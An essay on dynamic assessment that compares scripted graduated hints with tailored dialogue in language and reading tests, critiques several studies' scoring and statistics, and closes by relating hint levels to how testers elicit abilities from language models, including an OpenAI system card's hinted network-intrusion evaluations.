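The Swiss instructors had to keep to the program's hints even if they could see why a child was confused. In *Negative Feedback as Regulation and Second Language Learning*, an American study of adults learning English by Aljaafreh and Lantolf (1994), the tutor prepared no hints. The researchers wrote their list of hints afterwards, from recordings of what he had said. They were studying how people learn from correction and did not call it dynamic assessment, but many researchers who now use dynamic assessment with language learners have borrowed from their list.

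The students were three women on an eight-week English course at the University of Delaware, who spoke Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese. A placement exam had put them in the same class. Each wrote an essay every week and went through it with the tutor for 30 to 45 minutes. He first left her to look for mistakes alone, then joined her to work through the essay sentence by sentence. When they came to a mistake, he tried to give the least explicit help that would let her correct it herself.

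| Level | Help |
|---|---|
| 0 | The student looks for mistakes alone |
| 1 | The tutor sits down with her, ready to talk |
| 2 | One of them reads out the sentence with the mistake |
| 3 | The tutor asks whether anything is wrong in it |
| 4 | He rejects a wrong guess about what the mistake is |
| 5 | He narrows down where it is |
| 6 | He indicates what kind of mistake it is |
| 7 | He identifies the mistake |
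| 8 | He rejects a wrong correction |
| 9 | He gives clues to the correct form |
| 10 | He gives the correct form |
| 11 | He explains it |
| 12 | He gives more examples |

The tutor was free to skip levels or wait silently, although this looks like a list of graduated prompts. It would also make an odd script because at levels 4 and 8 the tutor only rejects a wrong answer. A student who guesses a lot will therefore hear these responses more often than one who stays silent, even if both know equally little.

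The most surprising entry is level 1, which counts the tutor's presence as help. The Spanish speaker had checked one of her essays twice, at home and in his office, and told him she had found no mistakes. Once he was sitting with her, she changed a wrong "of" to "about" without any hint. This fits the Swiss finding that children did better with an instructor than with a tablet. If the tutor's presence does help, a student who works "alone" in front of an attentive examiner is getting a little help too. But the Spanish speaker was also going through the essay for the third time, this time aloud, and that might have been enough for her to find the mistake.

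### One missing word

The Portuguese speaker and the Spanish speaker both left out "the" before the name of the United States. The tutor read the Portuguese speaker's sentence as far as "to", paused, and asked whether anything else in it was wrong. The learner immediately said "to the".

The Spanish speaker needed much more help. The tutor told her that something was wrong with the article and asked if she knew what articles were. She said yes, but then suggested "to" and "it". When he listed "the", "a" and "an", she tried changing "my trip" to "the trip". He asked which article goes with "USA", and she recited all three. Finally he said "the USA" himself, and she exclaimed that she understood.

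An ordinary test would have marked the same mistake in both essays. Aljaafreh and Lantolf conclude that the two women were at different stages, and that the Portuguese speaker was much closer to getting it right by herself. The conversation suggests they may have differed because the Spanish speaker did not know what the word "article" meant. If so, a fixed list of hints about articles would have been useless to her until it reached the answer.

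However, the two women did not get the same chance. The tutor paused after "to", which showed the Portuguese speaker exactly where the word was missing. The Spanish speaker heard only that there was a problem with an article somewhere near "my trip to USA", so it was reasonable for her to look at "my trip" as well. With a pause in the right place, she might have needed fewer hints. I doubt this explains the whole difference, but Budoff's objection applies to whatever part it does explain.

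### Needing less help

Aljaafreh and Lantolf also used the scale to measure progress. In their view, a student who still makes a mistake but now corrects it after a vaguer hint has improved. *Toward a Model of L2 Dynamic Assessment* (Poehner, 2008) illustrates this with two sentences that the Portuguese speaker wrote a week apart. The first was about friends who "can't went do the party", and the tutor had to point to the verb before she corrected it to "could not go to". In the second, she wrote that she "couldn't took both". This time the tutor only asked about the verb, and she pointed to it herself and changed it to "take".

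Poehner argues that a static test would have missed this change, because the learner got the verb wrong both times. But the first sentence needed three corrections and the second only one, so she would naturally need less help with it. Her clearest improvement was writing "couldn't" correctly in the first place, which a teacher marking the essay in the ordinary way could also have seen.

Later researchers disagreed about whether students need less help over time. In *Oral corrective feedback on L2 writing*, Erlam, Ellis and Batstone compared two kinds of feedback. One group got help tailored to the student, which gradually became more explicit. The other group, according to Poehner and Leontjev (2020) in *To correct or to cooperate*, was simply told the mistake, the correct form and the rule. The first group did not need steadily fewer prompts, either within or across sessions, and Erlam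 and colleagues questioned whether the gradual approach was any better.

Lantolf and two colleagues replied in 2016 by reexamining all the data from the original tutorials. They found that the students came to need less help overall, but a student might need less one week and more the next. In *Second language learning in the zone of proximal development*, Lantolf and Aljaafreh had already followed Vygotsky in arguing that slipping back is a normal part of development.

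It is plausible that a student's need for help rises and falls from week to week, but if it does, an examiner who holds only one session may test the student in a bad week. The theory is also hard to test if it allows for both progress and relapse. Researchers could fix this by stating beforehand how much less help they expect students to need, and after how many weeks.

Hossein Nassaji and Merrill Swain tried to find out whether it matters that help is fitted to the learner's needs. In their study, which Poehner summarizes, a tutor helped two students with English articles. One got help that became more explicit only as she needed it, and the other got help picked at random from Aljaafreh and Lantolf's scale. The first student began with the less accurate essay and ended with the more accurate one. The comparison is clever because both students got help from the same list, much as in the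 exchange of hints proposed for preschool children. With one student in each condition, though, the result may only mean that the first student was better at learning articles.

### Poehner's case for dialogue

Poehner believes that no list of hints can be complete, not even the scale from the Delaware tutorials. An examiner may start with a plan but has to be ready to drop it. He also wants examiners to pay attention to what students contribute, such as asking for a particular kind of help, questioning a hint or refusing one because they want to try alone. With fixed hints, the examiner records only whether the next answer is right, and a student who asks a good question gets the next hint. Poehner compares help to a dance, in which neither partner's steps make sense without the other's, and rejects the idea that it is a medicine examiners give in measured doses.

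Poehner and Leontjev describe a 16-year-old Russian-speaking boy in Estonia who had to form a noun from "wide" and had left the space blank. When the examiner read the sentence aloud, the boy said the word was probably formed like "length", then suggested "weight". This was wrong, but he had chosen the right pattern and seemed to know that the beginning of a word can change when it gets a new ending. The examiner used "long" and "length" to lead him to "width".

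A week later, the boy left another space blank where he needed to form a noun from "broad". This time he found the ending himself after the examiner mentioned that it was common in measurements, and he mainly needed help with the vowel. His blank spaces would have earned him zero both times. A year and a half later, he formed "depth" and explained that he had thought of "length". This is encouraging, although he had presumably had plenty of other English lessons in between.

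Poehner concedes that scripts are attractive when an examiner needs comparable results for large numbers of learners. He adds that institutions accustomed to test scores may accept scripted assessment more readily. Even Alex Kozulin, the head of research at Feuerstein's centre, used a test-teach-retest format for immigrants learning English in Israel, because there were so many of them.

Poehner worries that it may be unethical to withhold useful help. An examiner can keep to the script during the test and then go over the difficult items with the student, which delays the help by half an hour but keeps the results comparable. This removes most of the harm to the student, though it would not completely satisfy Poehner, who wants teaching and assessment to be one activity.

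Dialogue can also help with selection when the decision is simple. Poehner describes how Marta Antón used it to place university students in Spanish classes. The students watched a short film and retold the story in the past tense, and the examiner could interrupt. One student drifted into the present tense. When the examiner pointed this out, he said he had heard himself do it, and he retold the second half with only occasional mistakes. Another student could produce some of the past forms only when the examiner offered him a choice of two. Antón placed the two students in different classes.

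The second student's correct answers, however, are weak evidence about his Spanish. In all three choices that Poehner quotes, the examiner repeated the student's wrong word and then gave the right one. When the student said *jugué*, "I played", for example, the examiner asked whether he meant *jugué* or *jugó*, "she played". He could get every answer right by picking the word he had not used, so his repeated need for such choices tells us more about his Spanish than his correct answers do.

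### Two fixed hints, then the teacher

*Applying Interventionist and Interactionist Approaches to Dynamic Assessment for L2 Listening Comprehension* (Barabadi, Khajavy and Kamrood, 2018) combines fixed hints and open dialogue in one computer test. Thirteen teachers in north-eastern Iran gave it to 91 ninth graders. The pupils listened to twelve short conversations in English and completed a sentence about each. After a first wrong answer, they could read part of the conversation and listen again. After a second wrong answer, they got pictures and a short explanation in Persian. After a third, the computer sent them to their teacher, who talked with them in Persian and could lead them right up to the answer without giving it.

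In the first conversation, a man describes his uncle as funny and clever but not nervous. The pupils had to complete the sentence "His uncle is funny but he is not…" A boy called Ahmad typed three positive personality traits, all wrong, and asked his teacher for help. The teacher explained that the sentence needed a negative trait, and Ahmad found the answer.

The fixed hints failed because they were about the conversation, while Ahmad apparently had trouble with the sentence he had to complete, so more text or pictures would have helped little.

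Another pupil had to explain why a boy called Reza had stayed at home. The answer was that Reza had twisted his ankle. The pupil thought the computer was rejecting his spelling. When his teacher told him he needed a verb, he suggested "broke his leg", which was what had happened to Reza's friend. The conversation uncovered two separate problems, one with grammar and one with what had happened to whom.

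The scores reflected very little of this. The computer gave four points for an answer without help, three after the first hint, two after the second and one after a conversation with the teacher. Barabadi and colleagues got the richest information in the test from these conversations, but a pupil who needed a single remark received the same one point as a pupil who needed a long discussion.

### Three scores from twelve answers

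The computer produced an "actual" score, which counted only the answers that pupils got right without help, and a "mediated" score, which also included points earned after hints. Out of a possible 48, the average actual score was 21.2 and the average mediated score was 34.7. Barabadi and colleagues treat this large difference (*d* = 1.52) as evidence that the test improved the pupils' listening.

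But the mediated score can never be lower than the actual score, because pupils gain points for answers after hints and cannot lose any. The average would have gone up even if nobody had learned anything. The first hint also let pupils read part of the conversation, so some of the extra points may be for reading. The two scores correlated very highly (0.92), but this too is partly automatic, because every answer without help adds four points to both.

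The third score was a "learning potential score", which Kozulin and Erica Garb had devised for their work in Israel. It adds the gain to the mediated score and divides the total by the maximum. If *A* is the actual score and *M* the mediated score, the formula for this test is

(*M* − *A*)/48 + *M*/48 = (2*M* − *A*)/48.

Barabadi and colleagues use the learning potential score to compare two pupils who both had an actual score of 16. With help, one reached 35 and the other 26, so their learning potential scores were about 1.12 and 0.75. This is useful because the pupils would have looked identical on an ordinary test.

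The formula works less well for pupils with different actual scores, as we can see by working out what a single answer contributes.

| How the pupil got the answer | Actual points | Mediated points | Contribution to 2*M* − *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first hint | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second hint | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After talking to the teacher | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Did not get it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

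A pupil therefore gets more credit for needing one hint than for needing none. Someone who answered all twelve questions without help would score 1.00, and someone who needed the first hint every time would score 1.50. The formula is supposed to measure how well pupils respond to help, so this isn't exactly a mistake. But a teacher who ranked a class by this score would put some of the best listeners below pupils who could not answer any question alone.

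Barabadi and colleagues also conclude that difficult questions call for more flexible help. On the first six questions, which were easier, only about 3% of the answers came at the stage where pupils talked to the teacher. On the last six, 30% did, more than at either of the stages with fixed hints. These figures are not a fair comparison of the two kinds of help, because the conversation always came last. By then, the pupils had read part of the text, seen the pictures and listened several times, and their teachers were told to lead them almost to the answer. To compare the two fairly, the researchers would have to let half the pupils, chosen at random, talk to the teacher first.

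The test was also meant to assess many pupils at once. But only three of the thirteen schools had computer rooms, and some of those lacked headphones or speakers, so the teachers tested pupils one at a time on their own laptops. The computer therefore saved them little time, and they might have done as well to start talking with the pupils sooner.

### A test with only fixed hints

Poehner and Leontjev also describe a test in which the computer gave all the help. Twenty-five Russian-speaking pupils in Estonia practised English questions such as those with "do" and "does" in five exercises of up to seven items each. Pupils had only one attempt at each item, so they could not find the answer by elimination. The first mistake in an exercise brought a vague hint, and each further mistake brought a more explicit one, which the pupil could use on the next item.

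The pupils took the same test without help before and after receiving hints. On average, they formed 4.1 of 14 questions correctly the first time and 5.3 a week later. Fifteen improved and four got worse. Another 22 pupils heard only whether their answers were right, but Poehner and Leontjev do not give that group's results here, so it is hard to tell how much the hints contributed.

The correlation between the score with hints and the later improvement was only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance in a group of this size. If the need for hints shows how ready pupils are to learn, those who needed few hints should have improved more. Of two pupils who got nothing right on the first test, one scored 69 out of 140 with hints and still got nothing right a week later, while the other scored only 38 with hints and then formed four questions correctly.

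Poehner and Leontjev point out that Vygotsky's theory predicts that people with similar scores will develop differently. But it also predicts that assessment with help will give some idea of who will develop more. A session of nine to twenty-four minutes may have been too short to show this.

### Which kind of help teaches more

Some studies have compared the two kinds of help over several weeks of teaching. Zendehboudi, Shakibaei and Mehrgan (2026), in *Effects of Interventionist and Interactionist Dynamic Assessments on Pragmatic Comprehension*, randomly divided 162 Iranian adults with intermediate English into three groups of 54. One group got help from a fixed series of prompts, one got help through dialogue, and one had ordinary lessons. All three had nine sessions of about 75 minutes. Before and after, they took a 24-question test on what speakers in real conversations meant, and they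 also wrote an essay.

| Group | Comprehension before | Comprehension after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 10.9 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Dialogue | 10.1 | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary lessons | 10.3 | 11.4 | 1.1 |

Zendehboudi and colleagues give no effect sizes, but their averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate them. On the final comprehension test, the fixed-prompt group outscored the group with ordinary lessons by a *d* of about 1.0, and the dialogue group outscored it by about 0.55. The gap between these figures is misleading because the fixed-prompt group started with the highest average. The fixed-prompt and dialogue groups gained nearly the same amount, about twice as much as the group with ordinary lessons.

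Even this result needs some caution. The researchers' follow-up analysis lists a five-point difference between groups whose averages differed by less than two points. They also write that the dialogue group received graduated prompts, so it is unclear how differently the teacher treated the two groups.

The writing results are too inconsistent to use. Zendehboudi and colleagues conclude that fixed prompts and dialogue both worked better than ordinary lessons, and that dialogue worked best. But in their follow-up analysis, the dialogue and ordinary-lesson groups were almost identical, and the fixed-prompt group differed from both by about three points, apparently for the worse. They also report an average sentence length of under three words, which cannot be right for adults who were supposed to write 400-word essays.

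As in the preschool experiments, higher scores after lessons would not show which kind of help gives the more accurate picture of a student. Good teaching and accurate assessment can even conflict. A student who knows that every mistake will bring a prompt may stick to short, safe sentences. Her essays will contain fewer mistakes, which may please her teacher, but an examiner will learn less about what she can do.

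### A language model in the teacher's place

A language model could in principle talk to all 91 Iranian pupils at once, which would remove the main practical reason for using fixed hints. A developer would still need to limit how much the model gives away, and could do this by giving it Aljaafreh and Lantolf's scale, instructing it to start with the vaguest help, and using a second program to block any reply that contains the answer. Even with these rules, the model would have to identify what each pupil had misunderstood.

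Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two pupils who type the same wrong answer may get different help, just as they might from two teachers. The developer could make the program store its first reply to each wrong answer and reuse it, but that would turn the reply into another fixed hint.

Researchers can measure this variation much more easily in a model than in a teacher, because a teacher who has already helped Ahmad will remember him, while a model can receive the record of his three wrong answers a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts. If it gives the hint to look for a negative trait 95 times, its help at that point is highly reproducible. If it does so only 40 times, his score will depend a good deal on luck.

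A model could also give the same bad hint repeatedly, so researchers would need to check the hints' quality separately. They could mix the model's replies with replies that teachers wrote to the same pupils, and ask experienced examiners to rate them all without knowing who wrote each one. They could also look at the pupils' next answers, since a fifteen-year-old may not understand a hint that an examiner rates highly.

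## Predicting later achievement and guiding teaching

A pupil's next answer shows whether a hint worked, but schools usually want to know who will struggle with reading next year, or how to teach a child who is already struggling. The preschoolers scored higher after tailored lessons, but their scores don't show either of these things.

Researchers have studied how well dynamic assessment predicts achievement far more than how well it guides teaching. To study prediction, they give children a dynamic assessment, measure their achievement at the time or some months later, and calculate how strongly the two correlate.

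### Twenty-four studies

*The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs, 2008) reviewed 24 studies. According to the summary in *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?* (Dixon, Oxley and Nash, 2022), dynamic and static tests correlated about equally with achievement, but the dynamic tests explained some differences between children that the static tests had missed. The dynamic tests also helped to identify children who were likely to respond to teaching, and to tell bilingual children with a language disorder from those without one.

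Caffrey and her co-authors separated contingent feedback, which responds to a child's particular difficulty, from noncontingent feedback, which does not. This is roughly the difference between tailored and scripted help. Tests with noncontingent feedback predicted achievement better.

The labels are easy to confuse. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2023), in *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills and their implications*, report this finding correctly in their introduction but reverse it in their discussion, where they call graduated prompts contingent. Only the number of graduated prompts depends on the child, since their content is the same for everyone.

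The studies differed in much more than their feedback, so they don't establish that scripts make predictions more accurate. Psychologists who tailor their help often want to treat poor thinking as well as measure it, so they tend to see children with serious difficulties. Researchers who write scripts more often measure one particular skill in a broader group of pupils.

The choice of pupils alone can change a correlation a great deal. Suppose a test correlates at 0.60 with later reading among all the pupils in a district. A psychologist then gives it only to pupils with learning difficulties, whose scores vary half as much. Even if the test works the same way for them, the correlation will fall to about 0.35, because their scores differ less while everything else that affects their reading varies as much as before.

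The same script can predict reading disorder differently for different groups of pupils. Dixon and colleagues describe research by Petersen and others in which American children learned to read four nonsense words at the start of kindergarten. Among White pupils, the results explained 7% of the variation in reading disorder in second grade beyond what static tests explained, but only 2% in fifth grade. Among Hispanic pupils, many of whom were still learning English, the figure rose from 5% to 14%.

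The choice of outcome also affects how well a dynamic test appears to predict achievement. Caffrey and her co-authors found the highest correlations when researchers had made their own achievement tests, so a group of studies with many such tests would tend to show higher correlations whatever feedback it used. In Caffrey's dissertation, *A comparison of dynamic assessment and progress monitoring* (2006), a dynamic test given to 95 first graders in the autumn contributed most to predicting how well they read single words and nonsense words in the spring. Short weekly reading tests contributed most to predicting how fluently they read aloud, so the dynamic test would have seemed less useful if only fluency had been measured.

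To find out whether scripting itself improves prediction, researchers would have to assign similar pupils at random to scripted or tailored help and later give them all the same achievement test.

### Two kinds of script in reading tests

Wood and colleagues looked at a narrower set of tests, which cover the skills young children need to read single words: hearing the separate sounds in a word, linking sounds to symbols, and decoding (sounding out written words). The 35 studies included 6,683 children, who were five and a half on average, and reported 192 correlations between a dynamic test and an ordinary reading test. Only 116 of these were correlations with later reading. The other 76 were with reading measured at about the same time, so they do not show prediction in the usual sense.

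The average correlation with reading was 0.49. It was 0.54 for tests with graduated prompts (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.59) and 0.36 for the test-teach-retest format (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.56), which here included some tests without a first test. Based on the squared correlations, graduated prompts explain about 29% of the differences in reading and test-teach-retest explains about 13%.

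All the tests were scripted, so this comparison of two kinds of script provides no direct evidence about tailored help, though it may help show how strict a script should be. Graduated prompts fix what the examiner says after each mistake, while a teaching phase usually leaves more room for variation. Wood and colleagues suggest that differences in teaching style may have weakened the correlations for test-teach-retest.

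The evidence for a difference is weaker than it first appears, because the two intervals overlap. Wood and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.0001, but a rough calculation from the intervals gives about 0.05, which is above the threshold of 0.006 they set because they were making several comparisons.

They also analysed one feature of the tests at a time. Tests that used made-up words correlated with reading at 0.63 and tests that used real words at 0.45, a gap as large as the one between the formats. Decoding tests correlated at 0.56, and tests of linking sounds to symbols at only 0.32. If the tests with graduated prompts happened to have more of the features linked to higher correlations, their advantage would be due at least partly to the tasks rather than the format.

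Age could mislead in the same way. Two studies used the same test-teach-retest format, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 among 71 Dutch nine-year-olds, while one correlation was 0.57 among 280 American kindergartners.

Wood and colleagues advise clinicians to prefer graduated prompts where possible. Yet they suggest as an example a free test that uses test-teach-retest, because it has most of the other features they recommend. This seems reasonable, given how uncertain the effect of the format is.

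Dixon and colleagues saw no particular pattern when they compared eight studies that used graduated prompts with seven that used test-teach-retest. All 15 used dynamic tests to identify children who had, or would develop, a reading disorder. They could easily have missed a moderate difference, because they did not test for one statistically and the studies did not all report comparable figures. The formats also tended to be used to test different skills. Five of the eight decoding studies used test-teach-retest, and decoding tests generally identified reading disorder best, which could have hidden a weakness in that format.

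The two reviews can both be right, because a test can identify poor readers without accurately predicting everyone's score. A test that separates the weakest readers from the rest but does not distinguish average readers from excellent ones will correlate only modestly with reading scores. It will still meet the needs of a school that only wants to find the weakest readers.

How examiners score a session may matter as much as its format. In a study by O'Connor and Jenkins, which Dixon and colleagues also reviewed, children learned to split words into parts, as in "s-un". Their total scores on this task hardly improved the predictions, but using the number of trials each child needed to master it cut false alarms from 26 to 9.

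A dynamic test can also save time. Compton and colleagues started with a set of static tests for first graders and added either five weeks of progress monitoring or a single dynamic test of decoding. Either addition made the set significantly better at identifying future poor readers. One session is much more convenient than five weeks of monitoring for a school that wants to start extra teaching in October.

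### How two good examiners can weaken a prediction

Tailored help gives examiners more freedom than any of these scripts, which can lower a correlation even if every examiner helps well. Suppose Ms Keller and Mr Brandt each assess three children. Both find out what the children misunderstand and deal with it. But Mr Brandt explains more, so each child he assesses solves four more problems than they would have with Ms Keller.

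| Child | Examiner | Problems solved after help | Reading score a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ms Keller | 4 | 40 |
| Ben | Ms Keller | 6 | 60 |
| Cem | Ms Keller | 8 | 80 |
| Dora | Mr Brandt | 8 | 40 |
| Emil | Mr Brandt | 10 | 60 |
| Finn | Mr Brandt | 12 | 80 |

The assessment predicts reading perfectly among Ms Keller's children and among Mr Brandt's, with a correlation of 1 in each group, but the correlation among all six children is only 0.63. Cem and Dora both solved eight problems, but a year later Cem reads twice as well as Dora. If the school gives extra teaching to the two children with the lowest assessment scores, it will choose Ana and Ben and miss Dora, who will read as poorly as Ana.

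Neither examiner did anything wrong, and Mr Brandt's children probably had the better lesson. The school could correct for the difference between examiners by comparing each child's score with the average for the same examiner, which would bring the correlation back to 1. But this works only if the two groups of children are similar. If the school had sent its weakest pupils to Mr Brandt because he is good with them, the correction would hide how weak they were. The correction would also fail if Ms Keller were better with shy children and Mr Brandt with impulsive ones.

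Differences between examiners probably cannot explain the whole gap that Wood and colleagues found between the two formats. To lower a correlation from 0.54 to 0.36, the variance between examiners would have to be about 1.25 times the variance among children with the same examiner. In the example, it is 1.5 times. Differences that large are implausible when all the examiners have a script.

Scripts can weaken predictions too. If the girl who thought she had to copy the shapes had needed all six prompts, her score would have predicted trouble at school that she might never have. So whether tailoring helps or harms prediction depends on how much examiners differ and on how often children have difficulties that the script misses. Researchers would need to measure both in similar children.

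### Advice for the teacher

Carl Haywood, who worked with Tzuriel on how to validate dynamic assessment, thought prediction was a poor goal. Elliott and colleagues quote him wondering why psychologists want to be "fortune tellers". He wanted assessments that would help schools prove predictions of failure wrong. If a school correctly identifies twenty future poor readers and then teaches fifteen of them to read well, its predictions for those fifteen will look wrong even though the school did what it should.

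Tailored sessions seem well suited to guiding teaching. The examiner tries different kinds of help and sees which work, and the teacher can then use the same help in class. A teacher who saw only a total of 18 hints would know that the child needs a lot of help, but not what kind to give. Scripted tests can provide some of this guidance, as Guthke's error profiles did, but only about difficulties the designers expected.

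Elliott and colleagues also think dynamic assessment is most valuable for guiding teaching, but they conclude that the evidence for this use still comes mainly from case studies. Case studies can show that good advice is possible but not how often it works, because psychologists are more likely to write up their successes and because a child may improve simply from getting more attention.

In 2003, Elliott called for studies showing that an assessment had led to recommendations that teachers, parents or therapists understood and used, and that the child had then made progress that would have been unlikely without those recommendations. Fifteen years later, he and his co-authors reported that nobody had published such a study.

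The advice can fail at each of these steps. Critics have complained that teachers find Feuerstein's terms hard to understand, and a teacher who reads that a boy has an "episodic grasp of reality" may well ignore the report. Even a teacher who follows the advice may see no benefit. Elliott and colleagues cite a review by Kearns and Fuchs of 50 studies in which struggling pupils were trained in general thinking skills, with or without teaching in school subjects. Few of the studies showed that the training worked, and even fewer showed that it worked without the subject teaching. Tomas's examiner may be right that he answers before comparing, but practice in comparing shapes may not improve his reading.

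Reynolds and Shaywitz argue that children fail at reading for different reasons, and that schools will teach them all the same way unless someone assesses how they think. Fletcher replies that the best evidence for matching teaching to pupils comes from their strengths and weaknesses in academic skills. Fletcher's view fits the results of the training studies better, but it doesn't rule out tailored assessment, because an examiner can tailor help while a child is reading. If a girl reads "hope" as "hop", the examiner can try different ways of explaining the final "e" and tell her teacher which one worked.

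The evidence includes more than case studies. In *A review scrutinising the consequential validity of dynamic assessment*, Tiekstra, Minnaert and Hessels (2014) reviewed 31 articles to see whether dynamic assessment influences teaching and learning. They found good support for its more immediate effects and less for more distant ones, such as guidelines for practice. They also called for clearer descriptions of the teaching phase and the types of feedback. Without these, a teacher cannot repeat the examiner's help. Motivation had no explicit role in the teaching phases they reviewed, although Feuerstein blamed many poor results on fear of failure and lack of interest.

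The Swiss experiment with tablets and instructors adds little on this point because it did not test whether the results were useful to teachers. Büchli and colleagues found that the versions with feedback matched school grades no better than the static test did. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (2026) describes the experiment as an initial examination of how feedback can improve performance on tests of cognitive ability.

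Some researchers have tried to predict how well a child will respond to a particular treatment, which comes closer to teaching advice. *Dyslexia, the Amsterdam Way* (2024) describes using a dynamic test, in which children learn an artificial script, to predict how children with dyslexia would respond to a reading programme called LEXY. A clinic could use such predictions to plan more sessions for children who are likely to progress slowly, but not to tell whether a different programme would suit them better.

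### When a good prediction gives no advice

Suppose a school has two reading programmes, A and B, and is considering two assessments. The first gives each child a high or low score. The second reports whether the child responded better to explanations or to practice. The table shows how many points each group would gain on a reading test.

| Assessment | Result | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
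| First | High score | 10 | 8 |
| First | Low score | 5 | 3 |
| Second | Responded to explanations | 9 | 5 |
| Second | Responded to practice | 5 | 9 |

The first assessment predicts gains well, because children with high scores gain five points more than the others in either programme. But it doesn't help the school choose a programme, since A is better for every child. The second assessment doesn't predict who will gain more if the school assigns programmes at random, because both groups will then gain seven points on average. But if the school uses the results to choose each child's programme, every child will gain nine points.

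An assessment can predict later achievement well but guide teaching badly, or the reverse. The strong correlations for graduated prompts in reading tests do not show that counting prompts helps a teacher. Likewise, one child's progress after a tailored assessment tells us little about whether such assessments could predict later achievement across a large group of children.

An experiment on advice would need to compare pupils' progress under different recommendations. Examiners could assess many pupils and write a report on each. Half the teachers, chosen at random, would get their own pupil's report, and the other half would get a report on another pupil of the same age with similar test scores. All the teachers would know that the report might not be about their pupil, and observers would check whether they followed it. If both groups of pupils made equal progress, the reports might still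 contain good general teaching advice, but the examiners could have written that advice without meeting the child.

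## Fixed hints and scripted prompts in language-model evaluation

People who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to decide how much help to give. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer at once may get it right if the prompt tells it to write out the steps, and almost certainly will if it can run a calculator program. Testers call such help elicitation, a term for anything they do after training to bring out what a model can do.

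The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize each other. According to the institute, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would. The institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, so its main worry is underestimating them. A tester who uses a poor prompt could declare a model harmless when a skilled criminal could get much more out of it. Budoff had a similar worry that schools would underestimate children who needed only a little teaching.

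Tools and general advice help with every task. Some evaluations also give hints about the particular task, so they resemble graduated prompts much more closely. Each task corresponds to an item, each added piece of help corresponds to a hint, and the score is the least help the model needs to succeed.

### A rough plan or part of the solution

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a report on the two models' abilities and risks, gives a good example, though it does not mention dynamic assessment. To see how much help the models needed, OpenAI built two simulated computer networks in which a model had to reach protected information. In one setting, the model got the goal and access to a first computer. In another it also got a rough plan, and in a third it got part of a program that solves the task. OpenAI ran each setting 30 times on the harder network and 16 times on the easier one.

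| Help | Harder network | Easier network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | No model succeeded | No model succeeded |
| Rough plan | No model succeeded | No model succeeded |
| Part of the program | o3 and o4-mini succeeded | o3, o4-mini, o1 and o3-mini succeeded |

OpenAI used milestones to record how far each model got. On the harder network, o3 and o4-mini got much further with the rough plan than without it. A score based only on the least help needed would not show this progress, so the plan would seem useless. On the easier network, o4-mini passed every milestone when given only the goal, but failed at the final step. OpenAI warns that the milestones are a rough measure because its software could not detect some important steps.

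The models also had more attempts when they had less help. When OpenAI gave them the goal or the plan, it counted a success if any of twelve attempts worked, but when it gave them the program, it judged single attempts. The models with less help still failed, so the more generous rule did not matter here. It could have mattered because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts.

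Thirty failures still do not prove that a model cannot do the task. A model with a success rate of 9.5% would have about a 5% chance of failing thirty times in a row, and a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve new attempts. These results are also out of date. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a newer OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios of this general kind. The scenarios were different, so we cannot tell how much less help the newer model needs.

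### Starting again at each level

Jonas heard the fourth hint on the Leipzig item after three other hints and four mistakes, any of which might have helped him. He cannot forget them, so the examiner cannot find out what the fourth hint would have done by itself. A fixed version of a model retains nothing from earlier runs, so OpenAI could give it the rough plan before it had failed the task, and repeat this thirty times.

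Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks with three levels of help. At each level, it always solves some tasks, solves others half the time, and never solves the rest.

| Help | Always | Half the time | Never | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Rough plan | 20 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| Partial solution | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

If the model attempts every task once without help, it will solve the ten easy ones and, about 19 times in 20, between 6 and 14 of the twenty uncertain ones, for a total score of 16 to 24. Its score will usually be 30 to 40 with the rough plan and 66 to 74 with the partial solution. These ranges do not overlap, so one run per task at each level is enough to show that the help works on average.

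One run is not enough to find out how much help a model needs with a particular task. If the model solves the task half the time without help and every time with a rough plan, a tester who makes one attempt at each level is equally likely to record "none" or "rough plan". If the tester makes ten runs at each level and requires eight successes, the record will be "rough plan" about 95% of the time. A different cut-off could give a different record, but the result depends much less on chance than it does with one run.

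Running 100 tasks ten times at each of three levels takes 3,000 runs. The repetition reduces the margin of error on the unaided score from about 4.4 points to 1.4 if the tester cares only about these 100 tasks. If the tasks are a sample of a larger set, the margin falls only from about 8 points to 7, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about the ones left out. Real margins can be far wider. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for the model Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

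Repetition can also be expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run of the AI Security Institute's simulated-network test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with the best models. At that price, the 3,000 runs would cost $9 million to $15 million. A tester with a normal budget could afford only a few runs, and an examiner working with a child is also limited to a few attempts.

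Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, show how much luck affects which puzzles a model gets right. They gave two models 255 puzzles from a website where people write puzzles for each other, once with any hints the puzzle's author had added and once without. Only 40 puzzles had hints, so the other 215 were the same both times. On those, neither model's overall score changed by more than 1.4 percentage points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right.

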